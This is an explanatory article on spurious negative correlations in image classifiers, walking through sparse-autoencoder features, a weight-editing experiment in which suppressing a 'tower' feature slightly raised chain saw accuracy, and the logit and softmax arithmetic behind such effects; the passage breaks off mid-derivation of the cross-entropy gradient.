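# Spurious negative correlations in image classifiers: when suppressing a feature raises accuracy on an unrelated class

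## What does it mean for a feature to count against a class?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "church", "petrol pump" or "chain saw". Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels on many example pictures. Any pattern that happens to go with a label in those pictures can end up in the weights, even if it has nothing to do with the object.

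In a spurious negative correlation, an irrelevant pattern counts against a label. For example, a classifier might give "chain saw" a lower score when the picture contains a tower, although a tower has no bearing on whether something is a chain saw. The phrase comes from *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), in which weakening a tower feature inside a classifier slightly raised its accuracy on chain saws. Researchers have written far more about irrelevant patterns that count in a label's favour, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

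### From pixels to a label

Most of a classifier's layers serve to turn the pixels into a list of numbers called activations. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the final list has 2,048 entries. The last layer then turns this list into one raw score per class, the logit:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

Here xⱼ is the j-th activation, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to class i, and bᵢ is a constant for the class. The activation contributes wᵢⱼxⱼ to the class's logit. An activation of 2 raises the logit by 1 if its weight is 0.5 and lowers it by 1 if its weight is −0.5. In the simplest case, a feature counts against a class when its contribution is negative.

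Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with three classes whose logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A feature can therefore lower the probability of cat without changing the cat logit, by raising the chicken logit. From here on, a feature has an inhibitory effect on a class if it lowers that class's score *relative to the other classes*.

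This competition follows from the assumption that each picture belongs to exactly one class. When several labels can be right at once, developers usually give each label its own yes-or-no score, so the probabilities don't have to sum to 100%.

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The margin measures how safely it gets a picture right, and equals the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. If the picture above shows a chicken, the margin is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. If it shows a dog, the margin is 0.3 − 2.2 = −1.9, and the answer is wrong. Accuracy is the share of test pictures with a positive margin, and per-class accuracy is that share among the pictures of one class. A feature can shift every chain saw logit a little without changing the accuracy on chain saws, as long as no picture's margin crosses zero.

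### Features, and why researchers change them

A feature is a visual pattern that a network represents internally, such as a texture, a beak shape or a tower. Many neurons (entries in the list of activations) respond to several unrelated things, so features don't each have their own neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons because each feature is a *direction*, meaning a particular mixture of many activations, and the directions overlap a little. A feature is strong in a picture when the picture's activations point largely along its direction.

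To find such directions, researchers often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero entries by adding up one fixed direction per entry. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and large numbers of nonzero entries, which pushes the SAE to describe each picture with only a few entries. Stevens, Chao and colleagues used an SAE with 24,576 entries, 32 times the number of activations, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025).

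A person names an SAE feature by looking at the pictures in which it is most active. If they all show blue feathers, for example, the person calls it the "blue feathers" feature. It is unclear how far to trust such names. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe a feature from captions of image patches, then had a language model predict from that description where the feature would be active. They scored a feature as more interpretable when the prediction was better. These scores did not correlate with the standard measures of SAE quality, and the standard measures did not correlate with each other. So a "tower feature" is a direction that is strongly active on pictures of towers, but it may track tall columns against the sky, or something nobody has thought to look for.

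Correctly naming a feature doesn't show how it affects the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that, in vision models generally, a coherent set of top-activating images may not establish that the feature influences the output at all. The feature could be active on every blue jay but connect to the "blue jay" logit with a weight near zero, or it could accompany another feature that influences the output.

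Intervention gets around this. Researchers change the one feature, hold everything else fixed, and look at what happens to the answer. The procedure that Stevens and colleagues used runs as follows:

1. Encode a picture's activations with the SAE, and note the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
2. Change the value of one feature, for instance by setting it to zero.
3. Decode the edited list back into activations, and add the missing part back in.
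4. Run the rest of the classifier and compare its answer with the original one.

Adding back what the SAE fails to reconstruct keeps its errors from being mixed with the effect of the edit. When Stevens and colleagues weakened "blue feathers" in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. This is a single chosen picture, so it is little evidence of how often such edits work. But it does show that the feature affected the answer, which looking at top-activating pictures could not show.

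The same edit can also be read as removing a feature that counted against "Clark's nutcracker". The blue feathers had kept that class below "blue jay", which was correct because nutcrackers aren't blue.

### Ordinary spurious correlations

Many training pictures of otters contain water. A classifier can learn to treat water as a sign of "otter", and it will then do worse on otters on land. Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Spuriosity Rankings*, which measures the problem across ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In each class where they had found such a cue, they sorted the pictures by how strongly the cue was present, then compared accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. All 89 classifiers they tested did worse overall on the pictures without the cue.

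Water is a spurious feature for "otter", but different people use "spurious" to mean different things. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, so it comes from chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but a forecaster could still predict one from the other fairly well.

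Bell and Wang found very few machine-learning papers that follow the causal definition. They sorted the standards researchers use in practice into four: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether the correlation will hold on new data, whether a human would use the feature, and whether using it does social or ethical harm. These standards can conflict. For example, water might still predict otters well in new wildlife photographs but be irrelevant to what an otter is.

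Whether a feature is spurious depends on its relevance to the class. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a feature as *core* if it is always part of the object's definition, and *spurious* if it often appears with the object but isn't part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise refers to non-essential features, typically backgrounds, textures and secondary objects.

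A feature is spurious only in relation to a class, so the same feature can be spurious for one class and core for another. Water is spurious for "otter" but core for "lakeshore". Moayeri and colleagues found a neuron that responds to flowers, which are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

The classifier also has to use the feature. Bird feeders often appear in pictures of hummingbirds, but by the definition in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), that makes the feeder only a correlated feature. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful when a feeder with no bird in the image is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird".

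Whether a feature makes an animal a member of a class is a separate question from whether it changes the classifier's score for that class. Water doesn't make an animal an otter, but it does cause the classifier to raise its "otter" score. This mismatch is the problem, and it also explains why intervention is so useful. Bell and Wang note that developers usually can't intervene on the world that produced their photographs, but they can intervene on the network as often as they like.

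Moayeri and colleagues picked the five neurons that contributed most to the logit of each of 1,000 classes, then had reviewers judge the resulting 5,000 pairs of a class and a neuron. The reviewers judged 630 pairs, spread over 357 classes, to be spurious. The selection of neurons excluded features that lower a class's score, so the count doesn't measure how common those are.

### When the feature counts against the class

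A correlation can be negative as well as positive. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for testing reliance on backgrounds, allows for both kinds between a background and a label. Suppose a photo shows someone trimming a hedge with a chain saw in a churchyard, with the saw in plain view and the church tower behind them. The tower counts against the class "chain saw" if the classifier would score that class higher, relative to the other classes, with the tower out of the frame.

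To call this a spurious negative correlation is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

**The feature lowers the class's score.** This is the causal claim, and it is only about the network. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a concept inhibits a neuron, in the context of a given picture, if adding the concept to the picture lowers the neuron's activation. The same test works for a class's score, provided that score is compared with the scores of the other classes. The context matters because a tower might lower the score for "chain saw" in one picture and have no effect in another.

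**The feature and the class rarely occur together in the training data.** This is the statistical claim, and checking it requires counting pictures. Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, and towers appear in 2% of the chain saw pictures and 20% of all the others. Then 20 chain saw pictures and 1,800 other pictures contain a tower. Lowering the "chain saw" score for a picture with a tower is therefore justified within this dataset, because the chance that a random picture shows a chain saw falls from 10% to about 1.1% (20 in 1,820) if the picture contains a tower.

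For a feature to count against a class, it has to be rarer with that class than with the others. Being rare isn't enough, because most things are rare in pictures of chain saws, and a feature that is equally rare in every class carries no information about the label. A classifier may also ignore even a strong negative correlation, in which case the correlation exists in the data but the feature doesn't cause the classifier to score the class lower.

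**The feature has no bearing on what makes something a member of the class.** This claim concerns the meaning of the label, so no experiment on the network can settle it. Hesse and colleagues, who report that ImageNet classifiers often rely on missing concepts, illustrate their argument with the Irish setter. A classifier can recognise this dog partly by the absence of snouts that belong to other breeds, such as the Sussex spaniel. The other two claims hold for the spaniel's snout as well as they do for the tower, since the snout lowers the "Irish setter" score and presumably appears in very few pictures of Irish setters. But the snout is legitimate negative evidence, because a dog that has one is not an Irish setter.

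Singla and Feizi's core-or-spurious test needs a small change to work for features that count against a class. Under their test, a spaniel's snout would be spurious for the Irish setter class because it is not part of the definition of a setter. For such features, it is better to check whether the class's definition *rules the feature out*. A setter's definition rules out a spaniel's snout on the same animal, whereas a chain saw's definition doesn't concern what is behind the saw.

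Some cases are still hard to judge because each picture gets only one label. A tower is fair evidence for "church". If "church" and "chain saw" compete for the same picture, evidence for the first must count against the second, so part of the tower's effect follows from the design of the task. In the churchyard picture, either label could be defended, and the correct answer depends on what the person who labelled it took the subject to be. The tower's effect is more clearly spurious when the saw is unmistakably the subject and the tower still lowers the score for "chain saw".

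## What did the tower and chain saw experiment do and find?

Flovik, a researcher at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, set out to find the features inside a trained classifier and permanently strengthen or weaken them. The chain saw result was a side observation. Most of the study concerns a simpler edit, which weakens the main feature of a class until the classifier stops recognising that class.

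### The classifier and its features

For the main experiments, Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, by continuing its training from existing weights on Imagenette. This dataset has ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, petrol pump, golf ball and parachute. The standard version has 9,469 training pictures and 3,925 test pictures (about 390 per class). Flovik repeated the core analyses on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence.

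In both networks, the SAE worked on the activations just before the last layer. ResNet-18 has 512 of them, each an average over the whole picture. The transformer has 768, all from an extra token that summarizes the picture. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these activations, so it is easy to work out how editing them changes each class's score.

Flovik trained the SAE to minimise this loss:

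L = ‖A − Â‖² + λ‖Z‖₁

A is a table with one row of activations per picture, Â is the SAE's reconstruction of that table, and Z holds the SAE's own entries. The first term sums the squared reconstruction errors. The second sums the absolute values of the entries in Z and multiplies the total by λ, which was 0.001 for ResNet-18 and 0.01 for the transformer. When λ was too low, several features were active for a single class, which made the class hard to suppress, and when it was too high, some class-specific features never became active.

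Most SAEs set negative entries to zero, but the code in Flovik's paper does not, because the encoder and the decoder are both plain linear layers. A feature can therefore have a negative value in a picture, and the decoder then subtracts the feature's direction instead of adding it. The penalty also makes most entries small rather than exactly zero.

Flovik matched features with classes by averaging each feature's value over all the pictures of a class. In ResNet-18, each class usually had one feature that stood out, its *dominant* feature. Weaker features often represented finer details that several classes share.

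Flovik then used two methods to check what the features respond to. The first starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a feature's value, with penalties that keep the image smooth. For the "golf ball" feature, round shapes emerged and then took on a golf ball's texture. The second, Grad-FAM, produces a heat map of the regions in a real picture that influence a feature's value. It adapts Grad-CAM, a common method that does the same for a class's logit. In one golf ball picture, the strongest feature responded to the ball in general, the second to its surface, and the third and fourth to different parts of the golf club.

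Because features can be negative, Grad-FAM ignores the sign of each region's influence. A bright region affects the feature, but the heat map doesn't show whether it raises or lowers the feature's value.

### The edit

Once a feature has a name, the next step is to change how much it affects the output. Flovik does this by rescaling the weights of the last layer:

w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

- wᵢⱼ is the original weight from activation j to class i, and w′ᵢⱼ is the new one.
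- cⱼ is the j-th entry of the feature's direction in the decoder, so it measures how much the feature involves activation j.
- α is the strength of the edit.
- The minus sign suppresses the feature, and the plus sign enhances it.

If cⱼ is 0.5, suppression with α = 1 halves the weights from activation j, and α = 2 reduces them to zero. Larger values of α also give zero, because the "max" prevents a weight from changing sign. Enhancement with α = 1 multiplies the same weights by 1.5, and larger values of α increase the multiplier without limit. If cⱼ is zero, neither suppression nor enhancement changes the weights.

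The scaling factor depends on j but not i, so it is the same for every class. An edit that targets "church" also rescales the weights for "chain saw" and the other eight classes. The edit mainly affects churches only if the affected activations matter mainly for churches. It changes the logits in the same way as multiplying activation j by the factor in every picture, including pictures without the feature.

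This edit is less precise than the blue jay edit by Stevens and colleagues, which left all other features unchanged. Flovik's rule scales whole activations, so it also changes any other feature that relies on them. The rule uses only the size of cⱼ, not its sign. But the edit permanently changes the weights, so the classifier then runs without the SAE and as fast as before.

### Suppressing a class's own feature

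Flovik first tried the edit on a picture from outside Imagenette that showed both a golf ball and a church. The unedited classifier labelled it "church", and a Grad-CAM heat map mainly highlighted the tower. Suppressing the dominant "church" feature and enhancing the dominant "golf ball" feature each changed the label to "golf ball".

On the full test set, suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to near zero, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Enhancing the "golf ball" feature left accuracy on golf balls almost perfect, as it had been before. This shows that the edit did no damage, but it couldn't have shown much improvement, because few golf balls had been misclassified.

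As Flovik gradually increased α, accuracy on churches held steady and then dropped sharply. The classifier spread its answers for those pictures over the other classes. The same happened with the dominant features of the other nine classes, although the drop came at different values of α.

To compare classes, Flovik defined a critical threshold, α_crit. For a given picture, this is the strength at which the activations' total contribution to the correct class's logit reaches zero, leaving out the constant bᵢ. For mild edits, a simple formula approximates it:

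α_crit ≈ zᵢ / Rᵢ, where Rᵢ = Σⱼ |cⱼ| wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here zᵢ is the logit without its constant, and Rᵢ is how fast the logit falls as α increases. If zᵢ is 6 and Rᵢ is 1.5, the threshold is about 4. The formula applies only when Rᵢ is positive, so the analysis leaves out pictures in which suppression would initially raise the correct class's logit. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how much a class depends on its dominant feature, but it means α_crit can't detect features that count against a class.

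The model's prediction can change well before the correct logit loses all its support, so Flovik also recorded the strength at which accuracy on each class fell to 50%. In ResNet-18, this strength was close to α_crit. The gap was larger in the transformer, possibly because its logits tend to be closer together, so a smaller edit is enough for another class's logit to exceed the correct one.

### Suppressing the tower feature

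The tower feature isn't the dominant feature of a single class. Flovik describes it as a case of entanglement, meaning that one feature affects several classes at once. Applying the same edit to it produced a different pattern:

- Accuracy on petrol pumps fell.
- Accuracy on churches hardly changed.
- Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly.

Enhancing the feature had the opposite effect on petrol pumps and chain saws: accuracy rose for the pumps and fell for the saws.

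The church class hardly changed, even though churches often have towers. It has a strong dominant feature of its own, so most church pictures probably kept a positive margin after the edit. More of the petrol pump pictures must have had margins small enough for the edit to push them below zero. The tower feature may respond to tall, upright shapes in general, including pumps, in which case "tower" is too narrow a name for it.

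Flovik interprets the chain saw result as a spurious negative correlation, which would mean that suppressing the feature removed part of a penalty on "chain saw". The enhancement result fits this interpretation, since a stronger feature should mean a larger penalty. But it isn't independent evidence that towers are the cause, because both edits rescale the same activations, and a lower "petrol pump" score could also have led the model to classify some chain saw images correctly.

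The size of the effect is also unclear. Flovik shows the changes in a figure, but neither the original text nor the revised version gives the value of α or the accuracy for any of the three classes before or after the edit. With about 390 test pictures per class, a rise of one percentage point would mean about four more chain saw pictures classified correctly. A "slight" improvement could therefore depend on a few pictures, and the change in accuracy alone can't show whether those pictures contained anything like a tower.

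### Comparisons with other edits

Flovik compared the weight edit with two established methods on the task of suppressing a whole class. Like the weight edit, both methods reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and had little effect on other classes.

The first was an adaptation of ROME, a method for changing individual facts in language models. Flovik took the classifier's activations for one picture of a church and chose target logits for it, setting "church" to −10 and leaving the rest unchanged. A formula then gave a change to the last layer's weights that would produce those logits. This mostly alters the weights of the church class. ROME works from an example picture and a target class rather than a feature, so it has no direct equivalent of suppressing "tower".

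The second was activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations each time the classifier runs. To suppress a class, Flovik chose the sign opposite to the feature's average value in that class. Steering changes every picture's activations by the same amount, so each class's logit also shifts by the same amount for every picture. With the weight edit, the shift depends on the picture's activations.

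Flovik reports steering only for the dominant features of classes, so steering did not provide a useful second test of the tower effect. If steering against the tower feature also raised chain saw accuracy, the rise would be less likely to come from the particular way the weight edit rescales activations.

### Does the result hold up in other settings?

The study's four sets of robustness checks all concern dominant features too. They support the claim that the method can suppress a chosen class, but they don't test whether weakening a tower feature improves accuracy on chain saws.

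In the vision transformer, suppressing the dominant "church" feature again reduced accuracy on churches to near zero and left the other classes largely unaffected. The suppression strength needed varied more between classes than in ResNet-18.

Flovik retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and it reached about 80% accuracy. More features were shared between classes here. For example, one was strongly active for "baby", "boy" and "girl". Suppressing the feature most closely associated with "aquarium fish" still lowered accuracy on that class. Effects on other classes were limited at moderate strengths but grew at higher ones. Steering with the same feature gave nearly the same pattern, so Flovik attributes the weaker results to the SAE's failure to separate the features cleanly rather than to the editing method. Side effects on unrelated classes may be more common in realistic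 datasets than in Imagenette, though this experiment didn't look for classes that improved.

Flovik trained ten sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in random starting point and training data order. Each learned a different set of features, yet the curves for suppressing "church" were nearly identical, and the same classes were hardest to suppress. This is reassuring for dominant features, which are easy to match with a class by their average values, but less so for the tower feature. Another SAE might split the tower feature in two or merge it with something else, which could change the effect on chain saws.

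When Flovik fine-tuned several versions of ResNet-18 with different starting points and settings, the classes that were hardest to suppress changed from one version to the next. Batch size, the number of pictures a network processes before each update of its weights, made a large difference. With batches of 8 to 16, moderate edits reduced every class to near-zero accuracy. With batches of 64 to 128, the classes differed much more, and only some could lose nearly all their accuracy. For a few classes, accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered as the suppression became stronger.

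Flovik suggests that training with large batches makes features more entangled and therefore harder to suppress separately. This hypothesis is based on earlier work on batch size, and the study doesn't measure entanglement directly. If it is right, a classifier fine-tuned with a different batch size might not show the tower feature's effect on chain saws.

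## How can weakening one feature help another class?

Because Flovik's edit rescales the weights of all ten classes, it can raise some logits while lowering others. The edit helps the model classify a chain saw picture correctly if it raises the "chain saw" logit relative to the strongest of the other nine.

### How the edit changes each logit

Under Flovik's rule for suppression, the logit of class i, leaving out its constant, becomes

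z′ᵢ(α) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|) · xⱼ

As long as α is smaller than 1/|cⱼ| for every activation, the "max" changes nothing, and the formula simplifies to

z′ᵢ(α) = zᵢ − αRᵢ, where Rᵢ = Σⱼ |cⱼ| wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The logit then changes linearly as α grows, falling if Rᵢ is positive and rising if Rᵢ is negative. For example, if Rᵢ = −0.8, suppression at α = 0.5 raises the logit by 0.4. In ResNet-18 the activations xⱼ are never negative, so Rᵢ can be negative only if the class has negative weights on some of the activations the feature involves.

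The approximate formula for α_crit leaves out the pictures with a negative Rᵢ. Flovik also calculates the threshold without the approximation, but that version leaves out every picture whose logit never reaches zero. Both versions treat each logit independently, so neither can show that a picture benefits from a change in another class's logit.

The sign of Rᵢ shows whether the edit raises or lowers the class's logit, but removing only the feature can have the opposite effect. Suppose a feature adds 0.6 to one activation and subtracts 0.8 from another. Both activations equal 1 in the image, and the class has a weight of 1 on each. The feature lowers the class's logit by 0.2, so removing only the feature would raise it by 0.2. But Flovik's rule uses the absolute value of cⱼ, so Rᵢ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the edit lowers the logit.

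The straight line also stops being accurate at larger strengths, because each activation is zero once α reaches 1/|cⱼ|. Suppose one activation contributes 1 to a logit and has |cⱼ| = 1, and another contributes −1.5 and has |cⱼ| = 0.5. The logit starts at −0.5. Since Rᵢ is 0.25, it falls at first, to −0.75 at α = 1. The first activation is then zero, so further suppression only shrinks the negative contribution, and the logit rises to 0 at α = 2. A positive Rᵢ therefore doesn't guarantee that strong suppression lowers the logit.

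Flovik checked the straight-line condition at the critical thresholds of the dominant features. It held for most pictures in ResNet-18 but failed for most in the vision transformer. The tower experiment used ResNet-18, but without its value of α we can't tell whether the approximation holds there.

### Two routes to a larger margin

Accuracy depends on the margin, so the change in the correct class's logit is only half of the calculation. Let y be the correct class and k its rival, meaning the other class with the highest logit. While the straight-line formula holds and k remains the rival, the margin is

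m(α) = m(0) + α(Rₖ − R_y)

The margin grows whenever Rₖ is larger than R_y. This can happen by two routes:

- **The class loses a penalty.** R_y is negative, so suppression raises the correct class's logit.
- **The rival loses support.** Rₖ is positive, so suppression lowers the rival's logit.

Both can happen in the same picture. The margin can grow even if the correct class's logit falls, provided its rival's logit falls more. With R_y = 1 and Rₖ = 3, for example, the margin grows by 2 for each unit of α. A misclassified picture is classified correctly once α exceeds |m(0)| / (Rₖ − R_y), unless a third class has the highest logit by then.

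Weakening a rival class doesn't always help, because the correct class may depend on the same features. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a CIFAR-100 classifier that was made to forget the class "willow tree". Accuracy on maple trees fell by 26%, the largest drop among the remaining classes, even though maple had one less rival. The two kinds of tree probably share features, in which case the maple class lost more support than its remaining rivals did.

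Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, make the same split into two routes to explain why a classifier prefers one class to another. They estimate how much each concept contributes to the difference between the two classes' logits, then divide that contribution into its effect on each logit. Their concepts are directions in the activations, much like SAE features.

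They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with ten concepts for each class. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and several beagle concepts strongly raised both logits, so much of their effect cancelled out. One of the ten favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle". The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair, more of the concepts raised the "beagle" logit while barely raising the other or slightly lowering it.

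Visser and colleagues also removed concepts to test these estimates. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing two random ones. This supports using the difference between logits to predict an edit's effect. However, each of their concepts is specific to one class, so none is a general tower feature.

A gain can also disappear as the edit gets stronger. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed how a language model's output probabilities change as one adds a growing multiple of a direction to its activations. In their simplified model, which has a linear last layer followed by softmax, most probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. An output gains probability only while its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth rate of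 all the logits. As probability shifts to the outputs whose logits grow fastest, this average rises above the growth rates of most other logits.

The same reasoning applies to Flovik's edit as long as the logits change linearly with the strength of the edit. Suppressing the tower feature could therefore raise accuracy on chain saws at one strength and lower it at a higher one, if a third class's logit rises faster than the chain saw logit.

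### A worked example

Suppose a picture shows a chain saw in front of a tower. To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be only two classes and three features, each with an activation of its own:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for chain saw | Weight for petrol pump |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blade | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tower | 0.8 | −1 | 2 |

With no constants, the logits are:

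- **Chain saw:** 2 + 1 − 0.8 = 2.2
- **Petrol pump:** 0 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1

The margin is −0.9, so the classifier wrongly predicts "petrol pump". Setting the tower feature's activation to zero raises the chain saw logit to 3.0 and lowers the petrol pump logit to 1.5. The margin is now 1.5, so the classifier correctly predicts "chain saw". The softmax probability of "chain saw" rises from about 29% to 82%.

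The margin has grown by 2.4, of which 0.8 comes from the chain saw class losing its penalty and 1.6 from the petrol pump class losing support. The second change alone would have corrected the answer by raising the margin to 0.7, but the first alone would have left the answer wrong, with a margin of −0.1.

The edit only needs to remove more than 37.5% of the tower's activation for the answer to become correct, since 0.9 is 37.5% of 2.4.

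Hesse and colleagues show how a network can respond to a missing concept by combining a negative connection from that concept with a separate source of positive activation. The chain saw logit has a negative connection from the tower and gets positive activation from the blade and the machine. Removing the tower can only restore what the other features already provide, so the logit cannot rise above 3.0.

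If the chain saw's tower weight is changed from −1 to 0 and everything else stays the same, the logits are 3.0 for chain saw and 3.1 for petrol pump, so the answer is still wrong. As before, removing the tower lowers the petrol pump logit to 1.5, which corrects the answer even though the tower had no effect on the chain saw logit.

A count of correct answers therefore can't distinguish the two versions. The drop in accuracy on petrol pumps in Flovik's experiment fits the second route but doesn't rule out the first. Flovik also doesn't say what the wrong answers were, so it's uncertain whether the chain saw pictures that the edit corrected had previously been labelled "petrol pump".

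### Why a negative weight is not enough

The sign of the chain saw class's weight on the tower feature doesn't by itself show whether the feature makes the network less likely to predict "chain saw". Adding the same number to every class's weight for a feature changes all of an image's logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

In the first version of the example, the tower weights are −1 for chain saw and 2 for petrol pump. Adding 1 to both gives 0 and 3. The logits become 3.0 and 3.9, the margin is still −0.9, and the probabilities don't change. The negative weight is gone, but the classifier behaves identically on every picture.

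Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, prove this for any linear last layer followed by softmax and conclude that the part of the weights common to all classes cannot be recovered from the predictions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check with ten classes and 1,000 random sets of activations. After 100 random changes of this kind, each combined with a compensated change of coordinates for the activations, no probability changed by more than about 3 parts in 100 trillion, which is rounding error.

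Training doesn't give the common part a meaning either. *The Z-loss* (2016) points out that the gradients of the standard loss with respect to the logits sum to zero on every picture. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of an activation's weights over all classes at its starting value. Other training methods can change that sum, but this doesn't affect the predictions.

This also affects the split between the two routes. With tower weights of −1 and 2, the chain saw class accounts for 0.8 of the gain and its rival for 1.6. With weights of 0 and 3, the rival accounts for all 2.4. The total is the same in both cases, and only the total reflects the classifier's behaviour. We can say that the chain saw class in particular was penalised only if we specify what its score is compared with.

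One solution is to study the class's probability instead of its logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that does this, and notes that explaining the probability automatically contrasts the class with the others. Mathematically, the logarithm of a class's probability changes with an activation at the rate

wᵢⱼ − Σₖ pₖwₖⱼ

This rate is the class's own weight minus the probability-weighted average of all classes' weights. For the tower and the chain saw, it is about −2.1 whether the weights are −1 and 2 or 0 and 3. The negative rate reliably shows that the tower lowers the probability of "chain saw". But the most likely rival class dominates the average, so the rate would also be negative if the tower only supported "petrol pump".

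### Comparing with unrelated classes

A third class that has no link to the feature is a better reference. In the tower experiment, this could be golf balls. If removing the tower from a chain saw picture raises the "chain saw" logit more than the "golf ball" logit, the tower was counting against chain saws in particular. If the two logits change equally while "petrol pump" falls relative to both, the tower was only supporting petrol pumps.

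Suppose the golf ball class in the example has a tower weight of 0 and little support from the other features. The table shows how removing the tower changes each logit. The classifiers in the first three rows make identical predictions because their tower weights differ only by a constant added to every class. In the last row, the chain saw weight changes relative to the other classes' weights.

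| Tower weights: chain saw, petrol pump, golf ball | Chain saw logit | Petrol pump logit | Golf ball logit | Chain saw change minus golf ball change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1, 2, 0 | +0.8 | −1.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| −3, 0, −2 | +2.4 | 0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

The individual changes vary widely across the first three rows, but the comparison with golf balls is +0.8 in each. It is 0 in the last row, where removing the tower helps chain saws only by weakening petrol pumps. The comparison therefore distinguishes the last row from the first three, which accuracy could not do.

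The result depends on the reference classes. "Church" would be a poor reference, because towers are evidence for it. Any single class could also have its own penalty. If towers inhibited the golf ball class more strongly than the chain saw class, the comparison would make the tower look like evidence *for* chain saws. Using the median change over several unrelated classes reduces this risk. If all the classes without towers have the same low weight on the tower feature, the feature separates churches and petrol pumps from everything else, and chain saws are not a special case.

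Mean-centring, which subtracts the average weight over all classes, is simpler but can mislead. If "church" and "petrol pump" each have a tower weight of 2 and the other eight classes have 0, the average is 0.4, so mean-centring gives each of those eight a weight of −0.4. Each would appear to carry a penalty merely because towers strongly support two other classes. The median weight, 0, is a more sensible reference here.

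Mean-centring is also only one of infinitely many equivalent choices. Kadav and colleagues tried subtracting different multiples of the average from a language model's last layer. All versions gave the same predictions at first, but after the layer was stored with less numerical precision, subtracting four times the average preserved Phi-4-mini's predictions better than subtracting it once.

The comparison with third classes requires only the logits of the chain saw pictures before and after the edit. For the tower experiment, Flovik reports changes in accuracy, which are not enough for this comparison.

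### Edits in earlier layers

The arithmetic so far works because the logits are a weighted sum of the edited activations. If researchers edit a feature in an earlier layer, the change passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the logits, so its effect can't be calculated in advance from a single set of class weights. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore defines the effect of removing a feature as the difference between two complete runs of the later layers, one with the feature and one without it.

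Some later units may respond in ways that offset the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing early layers of a language model changed the output greatly but almost entirely indirectly, and that later layers compensated for part of the damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened and then reversed the main signal for the correct answer in language models that judge whether statements are true. Some later units pushed the output away from that answer in the unedited model, but this push shrank as the signal weakened, and eventually they pushed the output towards the answer. These responses were close to linear within the signal's natural range and levelled off beyond it.

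If image classifiers contain similar units, suppressing a tower feature early in the network could help the chain saw class by changing a third feature unrelated to towers. The size of the edit would also matter more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that in a transformer, the later layers add a non-linear response and a normalisation step rescales the result. When the edit is extremely strong, the logits approach values that no longer depend on the input.

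## Why would training make a feature count against an unrelated class?

A classifier learns its weights, so if towers count against chain saws, the link must come from training. The standard training rule easily produces such links because it lowers a class's weight on a feature whenever the classifier gives pictures with that feature a higher probability of being in the class than their labels justify.

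### How a picture changes the weights

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the probability p that the classifier gives the correct class. The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Writing p out with the softmax formula gives

L = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_correct

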